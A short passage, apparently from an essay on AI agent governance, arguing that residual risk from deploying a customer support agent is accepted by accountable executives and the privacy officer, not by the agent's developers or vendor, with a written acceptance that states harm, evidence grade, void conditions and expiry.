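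Some risk will remain after an approval, and somebody has to accept it. According to Clinton, only people with the authority to accept a risk may do so, and at Anthropic they receive the results of risk reviews through a live risk register and an executive council. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want policies to define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. The agent's developers and vendor shouldn't decide whether to accept the risk, because both have reasons to want an approval and neither would bear most of the loss.

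For the support agent, the CISO can vouch for the evidence, but the executive responsible for customer service should accept the risk, within a limit the company's leadership sets. Much of the harm would fall on customers, who have no say in the decision, so the company's privacy officer should also have to agree. The written acceptance should state the harm in plain terms, such as "one hijacked task can expose one customer's record". It should also give the grade of evidence behind that figure, the changes that would void the acceptance, and its expiry date.
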